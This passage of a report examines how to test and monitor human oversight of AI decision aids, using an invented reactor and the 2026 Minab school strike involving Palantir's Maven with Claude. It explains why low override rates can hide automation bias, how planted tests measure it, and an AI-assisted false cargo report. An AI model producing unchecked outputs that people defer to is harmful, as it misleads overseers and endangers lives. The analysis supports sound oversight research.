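The method is slower and more expensive than an automatic test of the AI, and it requires expertise to design the cases and analyse the results. Much of the cost comes from the number of judgements. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 85 to 45 percent, the company needs about 20 independent judgements with the AI and 20 without it. For a fall from 85 to 75 percent, it needs about 250 of each. Giving each operator many cases reduces the number of people needed, but an operator who meets several wrong outputs in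 an hour will become suspicious of the next output. The researchers are developing software to build test cases more quickly and a guide to simpler analyses.

Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed the method to help predict how people and machines will respond in untested situations. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method to industry, also lists this as a benefit. Such predictions are reasonable when the untested situation is a more extreme version of a tested one. If operators do steadily worse as the pressure falls faster, they will probably do worse still when it falls even faster. But the test results cannot predict how operators will respond to a frozen sensor if no test case included one.

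A supplier can patch the AI to correct each failure that a test reveals, but the researchers warn against relying on patches, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. The researchers would use test results mainly to help people recognise AI failures and recover from them. At the reactor, that could mean showing the time of the last valve movement beside the score, so that operators can see when the AI may be attributing a real fault to a harmless cause.

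### How reliance changes with use

One-session experiments like the nursing study cannot show how reliance changes over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They recommend estimating four effects, each by comparing two groups at the same moment. Suppose that, after six months, reactor operators who never had the AI make 80 percent of their decisions correctly. Those who see it for the first time that day score 90 percent, those who have had it all along score 84 percent, and those who lose it that day score 74 percent.

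| Effect | Comparison | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI all along, against never | +4 |
| Immediate | AI for the first time today, against never | +10 |
| Habituation | AI all along, against the first time today | −6 |
| Skilling | AI until today and then none, against never | −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A single-session experiment would measure a gain of 10 points, but the plant's lasting gain is only 4. The negative skilling effect means that, without the AI, operators now make worse decisions than if they had never used it.

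What to do also depends on whether the AI helps or harms decisions at each stage. If it harms them at first but helps later, operators can go through the learning period in a simulator. If the benefit fades, operators may have begun either to accept all of the AI's output or to ignore all of it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews, since the numbers alone don't show which.

A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would measure all four effects. Some participants have the AI throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. A trial with four monthly periods has eight groups. Under the proposed formula for the best group sizes, only about a third of participants still contribute to the global comparison in the last month, whereas all participants do in a simple two-group trial.

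A common alternative is to show each person the AI for a random selection of decisions. This needs fewer people, but habits formed with the AI carry over to later decisions and distort the comparison. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the AI more the longer they use it. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and constant use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial that shows the AI for half the decisions underestimates its global effect by 8 points. The earlier proposal to show Honeywell's predictions only during randomly chosen shifts could have the same weakness.

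In this model, people agree with the AI more often as their automation bias grows. Because the AI is usually right, this improves the average result, so the trial underestimates the AI. The model also counts all errors equally, so a plant that used the same measure could record progress while its operators became less likely to catch a failing pump.

Most plants have too few operators to use the double wedge on their own. In simulations of this model, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision. When habits changed a quarter as much, it needed almost 3,700. The analysis also assumes that participants do not influence one another and that the AI gives a single recommendation and never changes. Operators on the same shift talk to one another, so a trial would have to assign whole crews or plants to each group.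 A small plant could at least repeat its joint test after three months and after a year, with new cases of the same difficulty. But without a group that never had the AI, it could not separate the effect of the AI from that of ordinary experience.

### Running the AI silently

Before launch, a plant can run an AI on live data and hide its outputs from operators, as proposed earlier for Honeywell's assistant. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines such a silent trial as testing an AI in its intended setting without affecting patient care or the institution's operations.

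Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested an AI that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On stored images kept out of training, its AUC was 90 percent. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. The AI had predicted surgery for all 523 new kidney images, so it caught every real case and would have looked perfect in a report that gave only its recall.

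The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUC only to 51 percent. The team then noticed that the training images were compressed JPEG files, while many of the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 85 percent. Because the team had found this fix by trial and error on the same data, they needed a new test. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC reached 91 percent.

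Silent running also exposes errors in how developers chose their test cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running AI models inside medical records systems, gives the example of excluding cases because of facts learned only later. An engineer might test the reactor's AI on a year of readings but leave out the days when technicians later discovered that a sensor had been faulty. In live use, the AI has to score readings from such days too.

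There is little agreement on how to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation in methods and measures, and no clear guidelines.

At the invented reactor, the AI gives a false alarm about every 12 days, so a silent trial would need three or four months to estimate the false-alarm rate reasonably well. Pump failures occur less than once a year, so estimating how many the AI misses would take decades. *AI as an intervention* suggests using an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For the pump, this could be the bearing wear that technicians find at an overhaul.

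A silent trial cannot show how operators will respond, because they see nothing. For that, the company still needs the joint test.

### Checking for drift

Once the AI is in use, changes in the equipment, its surroundings or its data may make the AI less accurate than it was in testing. This is called drift. Engineers can look for it by comparing recent inputs with the training data. Kwong and colleagues suggest checking for changes in how the data are defined or collected, in the population or setting, and in working practices.

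Some of these comparisons are fast. The average of an hour's 360 pressure readings has a scatter of only about 0.05 points if their errors are independent, so a sensor that began to read half a point low would stand out within an hour. The readings compared have to come from matching operating conditions, because a reactor at half power may have a different normal pressure.

The same precision makes harmless changes look important. In the kidney study, the differences in age and side were statistically significant, but the file format caused most of the damage. An alert about changed inputs is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself identify the fault or prove that the AI has become less accurate.

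Input checks can also miss drift. Suppose the plant fits a new type of seal that fails after small pressure changes the old type tolerated. The readings stay within the range of the training data but now indicate greater danger. The plant can discover this only from failures or inspections, including random inspections of pumps that the AI did not flag.

Those inspections reveal changes slowly. In the earlier example with 1,000 pumps, a random sample of 85 unflagged pumps contained three degraded ones on average, and anything from one to six was normal. If the number of missed pumps doubled, the next sample would contain six on average, so one round would often fail to reveal the change. With quarterly inspections, the company might need most of a year to be confident that the number had risen.

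| Check | Time to the first sign of a fault at the reactor | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Data age | Seconds, if readings carry the time of measurement | Whether a recent reading is correct |
| Comparing inputs with training data | About an hour for a shifted sensor, months for slow wear | Whether the same readings now mean something else |
| Silent running | Days for a broken data link, months for too many false alarms | How operators respond |
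| Inspecting unflagged pumps | Months | Damage that inspectors cannot see |
| Waiting for real failures | Years | Anything in time to prevent the first one |

Silent running is also useful after launch. When a supplier offers an update, the plant can run the new version silently alongside the current one and examine every case where their outputs differ.

### Why a low override rate proves little

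The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that operators reject. It can be low because the AI is good and operators have checked it, or because operators accept everything. Managers who judge human oversight by this rate may mistake the second case for the first.

Wang and Baiocchi model whether the AI is right separately from whether the person agrees with it. Suppose two crews each receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 9,500 are right. The first crew has come to defer to the AI and accepts 95 percent of its recommendations, right or wrong. The second has learned when to doubt it and accepts 95 percent of the right recommendations but only 75 percent of the wrong ones.

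| | Crew that defers | Crew that discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected | 475 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 25 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| Override rate | 5% | 6% |

The second crew catches five times as many errors, but the override rates differ by only one percentage point. Managers could easily attribute that small difference to chance, or even prefer the first crew because it agrees with the AI more often.

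A good override rate also depends on how often the AI is right. In the earlier base-rate example, only 8 percent of alerts were real, so operators who recognised every false alert would reject 92 percent of all alerts. The override rate also excludes errors of omission, because when the AI misses a failure, it gives no alert to reject.

The plant can learn more by hiding the AI's recommendation in some cases while still recording it. Suppose operators' choices match the hidden recommendation 85 percent of the time, and match it 95 percent of the time when they can see it. The 10-point difference measures the AI's influence. If agreement rises as much when the AI is wrong as when it is right, operators are deferring to the AI. To check this, the plant needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and for real pumps it may not find out for months.

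### Planted test cases

A planted test case avoids the wait because the people who create it know the right answer. In a simulator, an instructor could freeze the pressure sensor at 100 while the pump fails, or have the AI report a failing pump while the pressure curve stays flat. The plant would then record the share of wrong outputs each crew catches and the share of right outputs it accepts. The first crew in the table would catch 5 percent of wrong outputs and the second 25 percent, and both would accept 95 percent of right ones.

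Some of the planted outputs have to be right. Otherwise, operators could score perfectly by rejecting all of them, and would learn that unusual cases always mean an AI error. The cases also need to include failures that the AI doesn't flag, to test whether operators check the pressure curve unprompted.

Test cases are easiest to plant in the analysis of in-service inspection recordings. A supervisor can add a recording of a steel part with known cracks to an inspector's queue, remove the AI tool's marks from one of the cracks, and disclose the test before the inspector signs the results. In a live control room, a planted false reading could lead an operator to shut down a healthy reactor or distract the crew from a real fault. Frequent tests may also lead operators to mistake a real failure for a test. With one planted failure a month and less than one real failure a year, nearly every failure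 they see is planted. Control rooms should therefore use simulators for these tests, although operators are more alert in a simulator than on an ordinary night shift.

The small number of planted errors also limits these results. A crew that catches all 20 in a year could still have a true miss rate of about 14 percent.

The plant should also measure how long operators take to detect each AI error. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends recording the time to a decision as well as its accuracy. Operators who skip checking also decide quickly, so a better measure is the time from when the raw readings first contradict the AI to when the operator says that the AI may be wrong.

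Test results have to include the errors that operators never detect. Suppose ten operators face the frozen sensor, and six notice it after 200 seconds on average, while four never do. That average is well below the latest decision time of 540 seconds, but it leaves out the four operators who would have let the reactor reach its safety limit. The plant should report how many operators detected the error early enough to act.

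A longer simulation can also show whether operators recover. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes work by Gorman and colleagues, who measured how people and machines behaved before, during and after a disturbance in a simulation. The committee called this promising but wanted more research to develop and validate such methods. At the reactor, instructors could restore the sensor and see whether operators go back to checking the score sensibly or distrust it for the rest of the shift.

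### When to retrain or withdraw the AI

The Flight Safety Foundation's forum report suggests that organisations define triggers for retraining an AI and criteria for retiring it. There is little experience to guide them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

The plant should set its limits before it sees the results, because managers who already depend on an AI have reasons to explain away bad results. At the reactor, operators might return to the ordinary pressure alarm whenever essential inputs are out of date or outside the range of the training data. Engineers might investigate if the AI's average time to detect simulated failures exceeds 250 seconds, compared with the planned 230. The plant might withdraw the AI if operators catch fewer than 15 of 20 planted errors.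 These limits are illustrations, and a real plant would base its own on its time margin and the harm that a miss could cause.

Retraining is the right response only if the model is at fault. Kwong and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by correcting the image format, before any retraining. If the problem is that operators check the outputs less than they used to, a more accurate model could make them check even less.

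An update also makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete. The new version may make errors in different situations, so operators who have learned when to doubt the old version may doubt the new one at the wrong times. The National Academies note that most safety standards already require companies to control versions, and to test and recertify a system after changes. They expect that these rules will need to be expanded for machine learning, where models may change regularly. If the supplier updated the reactor's AI every month and a joint test took three months, the plant would always be using a version it had not tested with its operators.

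Withdrawing the AI may not return the plant to its earlier level of safety. In the hypothetical trial, operators who lost the AI after six months made 74 percent of their decisions correctly, compared with 80 percent for those who never had it. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests fallback procedures for when an AI fails, and training in their use. Regular simulator sessions without the AI would let reactor operators practice these procedures and would show whether they can still run the plant safely without it.

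## The Minab school strike: old data, warnings and haste

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike reportedly involved several of the hazards described so far. Planners worked in haste from a record that still listed the site as military, and commanders set aside warnings about old data. Some staff also expected an AI-enabled targeting system to catch such errors.

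The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, most of whom spoke to CNN or Bloomberg. Bloomberg published detailed accounts in June and September, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The September article draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

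The death toll is uncertain. According to the US news site SAN, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The state-aligned Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports that the Minab prosecutor later gave the same totals as Amnesty. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that in November Iran's Press TV put the toll at 168 people, including 123 children. The figure of 168 has therefore been used both for the children killed and for all the dead. Associated Press (2026) says that the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack have both made independent reporting harder.

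### A school listed as a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's military. By 2016, SAN reports, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image that Bloomberg examined shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

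The US targeting record did not reflect these changes. An analyst noticed them in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a June Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and the analyst's note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

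The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. Updating records is also slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the US set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year.

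By February 2026, the data in the Minab record were about ten years old, but the imagery seems to have been newer. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery last updated seven years earlier, which would date it to about 2019. The pitch and play markings were visible by 2018. If the reported age is right, even the old imagery probably showed a school, and the main fault was that nobody compared it with the label.

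### Warnings set aside

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some Iranian records were out of date and needed rechecking. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first and left many fixed sites for later. This order is understandable because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change, and that becomes more likely the longer the building goes unchecked.

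Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the alerts, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

An alert that a record is old helps little if most records are old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 target records carry the alert, and five of those 600 are really schools or hospitals. A record with the alert then has a 1 in 120 chance of being one of the five, compared with 1 in 200 for any record on the list. Commanders who wanted to attack quickly could easily treat such an alert as routine. The analyst's remark was far more useful because it described what had changed at this site, but it was in the wrong system.

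### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers assessed the targets before the attack, so this figure does not show how long they spent on each one. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express, in an explainer based largely on Bloomberg's account, says planners had days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed. A group of Democratic senators disputes the need for such haste. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

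A few days could have been enough for a basic check. Assuming an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a recent image with the record, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for an assumed team of 20. Such a check might well reveal a playground, though it would not bring every record up to date.

A commander can also order target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. The step is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the attack, vetted targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is unclear from published accounts whether this vetting covered the school.

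Specialists in preventing civilian harm could also have checked the target, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. Their review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years, and Bloomberg notes that it might not have exposed the error. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these specialist teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, and that CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. A CENTCOM spokesman denied that the command had only one person on this work, according to the Associated Press, but gave no other number.

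### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and lets military staff plan strikes in a single program. It used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use the two together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

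According to Bloomberg's September account in the Los Angeles Times, staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets. The site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The site then went through further stages of human review. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout.

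These later reviews may have added little protection. If five reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong classifications, and their misses are independent, only about one error in 3,000 gets past all five. But if all five start from the same database entry and none looks for other evidence, they will probably all make the same mistake. For example, a lawyer who reads "naval facility" in the entry can judge whether the law permits an attack on a naval facility, but cannot tell from the entry whether the building is one.

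Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and officials could not explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. If staff assumed the record was sound because Maven had not flagged it, they made an error of omission. Whether this was automation bias depends on whether they had the time and means to check.

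CNN and Bloomberg describe somewhat different failures. CNN reports that commanders received warnings and overrode them, while Bloomberg reports that staff relied on Maven to warn them and were confident in the wrong classification. Both accounts can be true if the people who saw the warnings were not the ones who relied on Maven, or if the warnings did not appear in Maven at all. The published reporting does not establish whether either was the case.

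### Whether people or the AI-enabled process failed

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people and their records were at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told the news site Semafor that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets the US had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the changes in the images or had failed to enter what they knew. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or simply searching the internet, where a list of Iranian businesses included the school.

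Staff reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, after 2019, and left the record wrong even without the pressure of an imminent attack. This supports the explanation, since the same mistake could have happened in a slower campaign. The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is weaker, because someone would have had to ask for the search and then act on the result. Albergotti was writing before CNN reported that the platform already contained warnings and that commanders had bypassed them.

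Bloomberg's sources put more weight on haste and reliance on Maven. They said small failures added up, and the old record led to a strike because the remaining checks were rushed or missing. CNN's sources independently support the account of haste, but the claim about AI rests mainly on Bloomberg's unnamed officials. Maven's output for the site has not been made public, nor has any record of how reviewers used it. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Maven project, told Semafor that relying too much on machine outputs could cut short human review, but he was describing a future risk.

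Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures do not help much in understanding the Minab strike, because they are old and measure how well the software recognises objects in images, while the reported error was already in the database.

The military probably has evidence of how much each cause contributed, and it could collect more by repeating the review with people who do not know the case.

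| Evidence | If people and old records were the main cause | If reliance on AI and speed were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| What Maven displayed for the site | The same label and warning as the database | The label without its age or warning |
| What reviewers opened | Recent images, which they misread | Only Maven's entry |
| Error rates in earlier, slower campaigns | About as many wrong targets per thousand | Clearly fewer wrong targets per thousand |
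| A repeat of the review without Maven and with ample time | Most reviewers still approve the site | Most reviewers reject it |

The repeat would need four groups of reviewers to separate the effect of Maven from that of haste, one for each combination of Maven or no Maven and little or ample time. On present evidence, the old record is the best-established cause, followed by haste. Maven plausibly contributed, but nobody outside the investigation can say how much.

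### An investigation that remains unpublished

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). CENTCOM received the findings in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was to further examine failures that went back years. *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed*, from the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, relays a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the US elections in November. No published version had come to light by late November.

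As of early July, military analysts also had not done a standard review of all the intelligence on the strike. Cohen reports that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although the material could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. News of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse likewise did not reach the people who needed it.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, because the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Iran has since begun legal proceedings in the US and four European countries, according to Sputnik.

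### Changes to US targeting

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors they miss or how many false alarms they raise.

Even a fairly imprecise function could be useful. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags four of them and 2 percent of the correct targets. Reviewers then have about 24 flagged targets to examine, of which one in six is wrong. The fifth wrong target becomes more dangerous if reviewers assume that unflagged targets are correct. Before the strike, some staff seem to have assumed this, though the system may not have been checking at all.

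The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. Under an updated section, commands should set guidance for reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. The doctrine also calls for systems that share target data instead of relying on local databases, but MIDB remains the authoritative source, according to the Los Angeles Times. In June, the Pentagon introduced a project using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for checks such as comparing targets with public maps. Such a comparison might have revealed the school, if someone had been required to resolve the discrepancy before the strike.

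The military is using Maven more widely. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it an official long-term programme and pushed all the armed services to adopt it by September, as Military Times reports, citing Reuters. The government has also barred Anthropic from supplying the military and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

### The Chinese ship

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a September CNN report of a case in which AI may have helped create the false information. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody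 discovered the error. One source thought the incident "almost started a war".

It is not publicly known how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. The AI may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct output or given the AI a bad source. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, but showing this would require evidence that the analyst could have checked the claim and didn't. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told him that poor analysts failed to question or report the source of their data long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

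## Setting who decides, on what evidence and by when

Before the Minab strike, commanders could approve targets despite alerts that the records were old. A written procedure can settle in advance what people must do after an alert, who may overrule it and what happens if nobody responds. It also saves time in an emergency, because a reactor operator does not have to weigh the cost of a shutdown while the core heats up.

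### A procedure for the reactor

The earlier time budget gives the reactor's operator 150 seconds to diagnose the fault and 60 to decide. But the operator does not need a diagnosis to shut the reactor down, since a broken pump and a blocked valve require the same command. The procedure can instead require the operator to check only for good evidence that the alert is false. An operator who finds none within 90 seconds shuts the reactor down and diagnoses the fault afterwards.

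| Question | Rule at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Who has authority? | The operator can shut down without asking anyone |
| Which alerts require action? | Every pump alert: the operator either clears it or shuts down |
| What must the operator check? | The current in the pump's motor, which the AI does not use, and when the pressure reading last changed |
| When does the operator escalate? | When the check gives no clear answer after 90 seconds; the supervisor then has 60 seconds |
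| What if data are old or sources conflict? | Old data cannot clear an alert, and the reactor keeps running only if operator and supervisor both agree |
| What if nobody decides? | The control system shuts the reactor down four minutes after the alert |

The last rule adds an automatic shutdown, which the invented reactor has lacked until now.

Noticing the alert takes 30 seconds, the check 90 and the command 60, so the operator finishes 180 seconds after the alert. The 240 seconds before the alert and the reactor's 120-second response bring the total to 540 seconds. The time margin grows from 60 to 180 seconds, even though the procedure now includes a check that did not fit before. A call to the supervisor reduces the margin to 120 seconds. If the human work took twice as long as planned, it would use up the whole margin and leave no time for a call. These durations are hypothetical, and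 crews would have to demonstrate them in a simulator.

The rules on authority deliberately let one person order the safe action but require two to keep the reactor running when the evidence conflicts. If the supervisor could veto a shutdown, the operator would have to wait for an answer just when time is short.

The procedure must also cover a score that is missing or out of date when no alert is showing. The operator should not treat this as a low score. At the reactor, the operator could ask a technician to read a gauge at the pump, and reduce power if no reading arrives within a set time.

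### How likely a hazard must be

An operator can make two costly errors, acting when there is no hazard and failing to act when there is one. Let F be the cost of a needless shutdown. Let M be the cost of a missed failure, meaning the extra harm compared with shutting down in time. If p is the probability that the pump is failing, the expected costs are

shutting down: (1 − p)·F

carrying on: p·M

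Shutting down is cheaper when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > F/(F + M)

If a missed failure is 50 times as bad as a needless shutdown, then F = 1, M = 50 and the threshold for shutting down is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Shutting down is therefore justified even when only 8 percent of alerts are real. Carrying on has an expected loss of 0.08 × 50 = 4, while shutting down has an expected loss of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92.

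About 11 of every 12 shutdowns will turn out to be needless, so this can feel wrong to the operator. Those 11 shutdowns cost 11 units in total, while the failure that the twelfth prevents would cost 50.

The action threshold is different from the AI's alert threshold, which engineers set on the AI's score. That score may not be a true probability, so to apply the action threshold, the plant needs to know what share of similar alerts proved to be real. An operator who compared an uncalibrated score, whether 90 percent or 1 percent, with the 2 percent action threshold could easily make the wrong choice.

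The formula also assumes that a shutdown prevents the harm. If it often comes too late, it is worth less, and the threshold rises.

### When to wait for more evidence

Shutting down at once is better than ignoring the alert, but a quick check may be better than either. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence can arrive before the latest decision time and could change the decision.

The earlier base-rate example had 218 alerts, 18 of them real. Suppose a motor-current check is wrong 7 percent of the time, for both healthy and failing pumps, and its errors are independent of the AI's. The table uses F = 1 and M = 50.

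| Policy | Needless shutdowns | Failures not prevented | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 18 | 900 |
| Shut down at every alert | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Check first, with enough time | 14 | about 1.3 | 77 |
| Check first, but too late to prevent harm | 14 | 18 | more than 900 |

If the check points to a failure, the probability of failure rises from 8 to about 54 percent, and the operator should shut down the reactor. If it points to a healthy pump, the probability falls to about 0.7 percent, which is below the threshold, and the reactor can keep running. The check is useful because the two results lead to different decisions.

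In this example, shutting down at once becomes cheaper than checking first if the check makes more than about one in seven otherwise effective shutdowns too late to prevent harm. The plant therefore needs to know how often the check finishes in time, as well as whether it does on average.

A check can be pointless even when there is plenty of time for it. If M were 500, the threshold would be 0.2 percent. A reassuring result would still leave the probability at 0.7 percent, so the operator should shut down whatever the motor current shows.

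The same reasoning applies to waiting 10 seconds for another pressure reading. The operator can wait if the reading could move the probability across the threshold and enough time would remain to act. At the latest decision time, waiting has no further value, so the operator should act on the best estimate available, and a probability of 8 percent is high enough to justify action.

### If people dispute the costs

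Deciding whether to shut down a reactor does not require an exact figure for the harm an accident would do. Nobody can give one, and people disagree about how to weigh deaths against lost production. At the 8 percent alert rate, a shutdown is the better choice whenever a missed failure is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless shutdown. An expert who puts the ratio at 20 and one who puts it at 500 would both choose to shut down.

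The probability can be uncertain too. If engineers think that between 4 and 12 percent of alerts are real, the decision is the same anywhere in that range, because all of it is above the 2 percent threshold.

The dispute is harder to avoid when alerts are less reliable. The detector in the time budget gives about 31 false alarms a year. If the pump fails once in five years, only about one alert in 160 is real. An immediate shutdown then makes sense only if a missed failure is at least about 160 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Experts whose estimates of that ratio run from 20 to 500 would disagree about whether to shut down. The plant could improve the check instead of the cost estimates. It could also look for a cheaper first step. If reducing power costs a tenth as much as a shutdown and leaves enough time for the check, it is justified when at least about 0.2 percent of alerts are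 real, and here about 0.6 percent are.

Even if a plant refuses to choose a ratio for how much worse a missed failure is than a needless shutdown, its rules for handling alerts imply one. For example, managers who tell operators to ignore an alert that is real 8 percent of the time are treating a missed failure as less than 11 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Writing the ratio down lets other people challenge it.

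They may have good reason to, because a company does not bear all the costs of an accident. If it counts only its own losses and sets the ratio M at 8, its threshold is 11 percent, and it would carry on after an alert with an 8 percent chance of being real. If harm to the public brings M to 50, that choice is wrong for everyone else. A regulator should therefore have a say in the ratio, and the operator should not have to settle it alone at night.

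### If repeated shutdowns make people stop complying

Operators who repeatedly shut down for false alarms may begin to ignore the alerts. This objection is serious because the simple formula leaves out how one false alarm affects the response to the next alert.

If operators came to ignore 30 percent of alerts, they would miss about five of the 18 real failures in the base-rate example. The total cost would rise from 200 to 410, still below the 900 for ignoring every alert but far above the 77 for checking first.

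If operators start ignoring alerts, that can also change which of two alert systems is better. The filter described earlier leaves about 16 real alerts and 20 false ones but hides almost two real failures. If M is 500 and operators obey every alert, the filtered system costs 920 and the unfiltered one 200. But if they ignored more than about 8 percent of the unfiltered alerts, the filtered system would be better.

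So the plant has to measure compliance, for example with planted cases in a simulator, and choose its policy accordingly. It should also tell operators how many needless shutdowns to expect, because a crew that expects 11 for each real failure has less reason to conclude after the fifth that the alerts are worthless. Even with this warning, managers would probably switch off the detector with 31 false alarms a year if each one triggered a shutdown, and the plant would then lose the real alerts as well.

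### If nobody decides in time

An automatic default protects the reactor when the operator is absent, overloaded or still arguing with the supervisor. It also saves the minute that a person needs to give the command. But its timer starts at the alert, and some alerts come late. If detection times vary as calculated earlier, a three-minute timer would act soon enough in about 95 percent of failures, a four-minute timer in 89 percent and a five-minute timer in 78 percent. The four-minute timer gives the operator time to call the supervisor, but it would shut the reactor down too late in about one failure in nine.

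The default must not depend on the component that may have failed. A timer that starts with the AI's alert will not start if the AI misses the failure, so the reactor also needs a low-pressure trip, an automatic shutdown triggered directly by a pressure sensor. That sensor should be separate from the AI's, or one frozen reading could disable both the alert and the trip.

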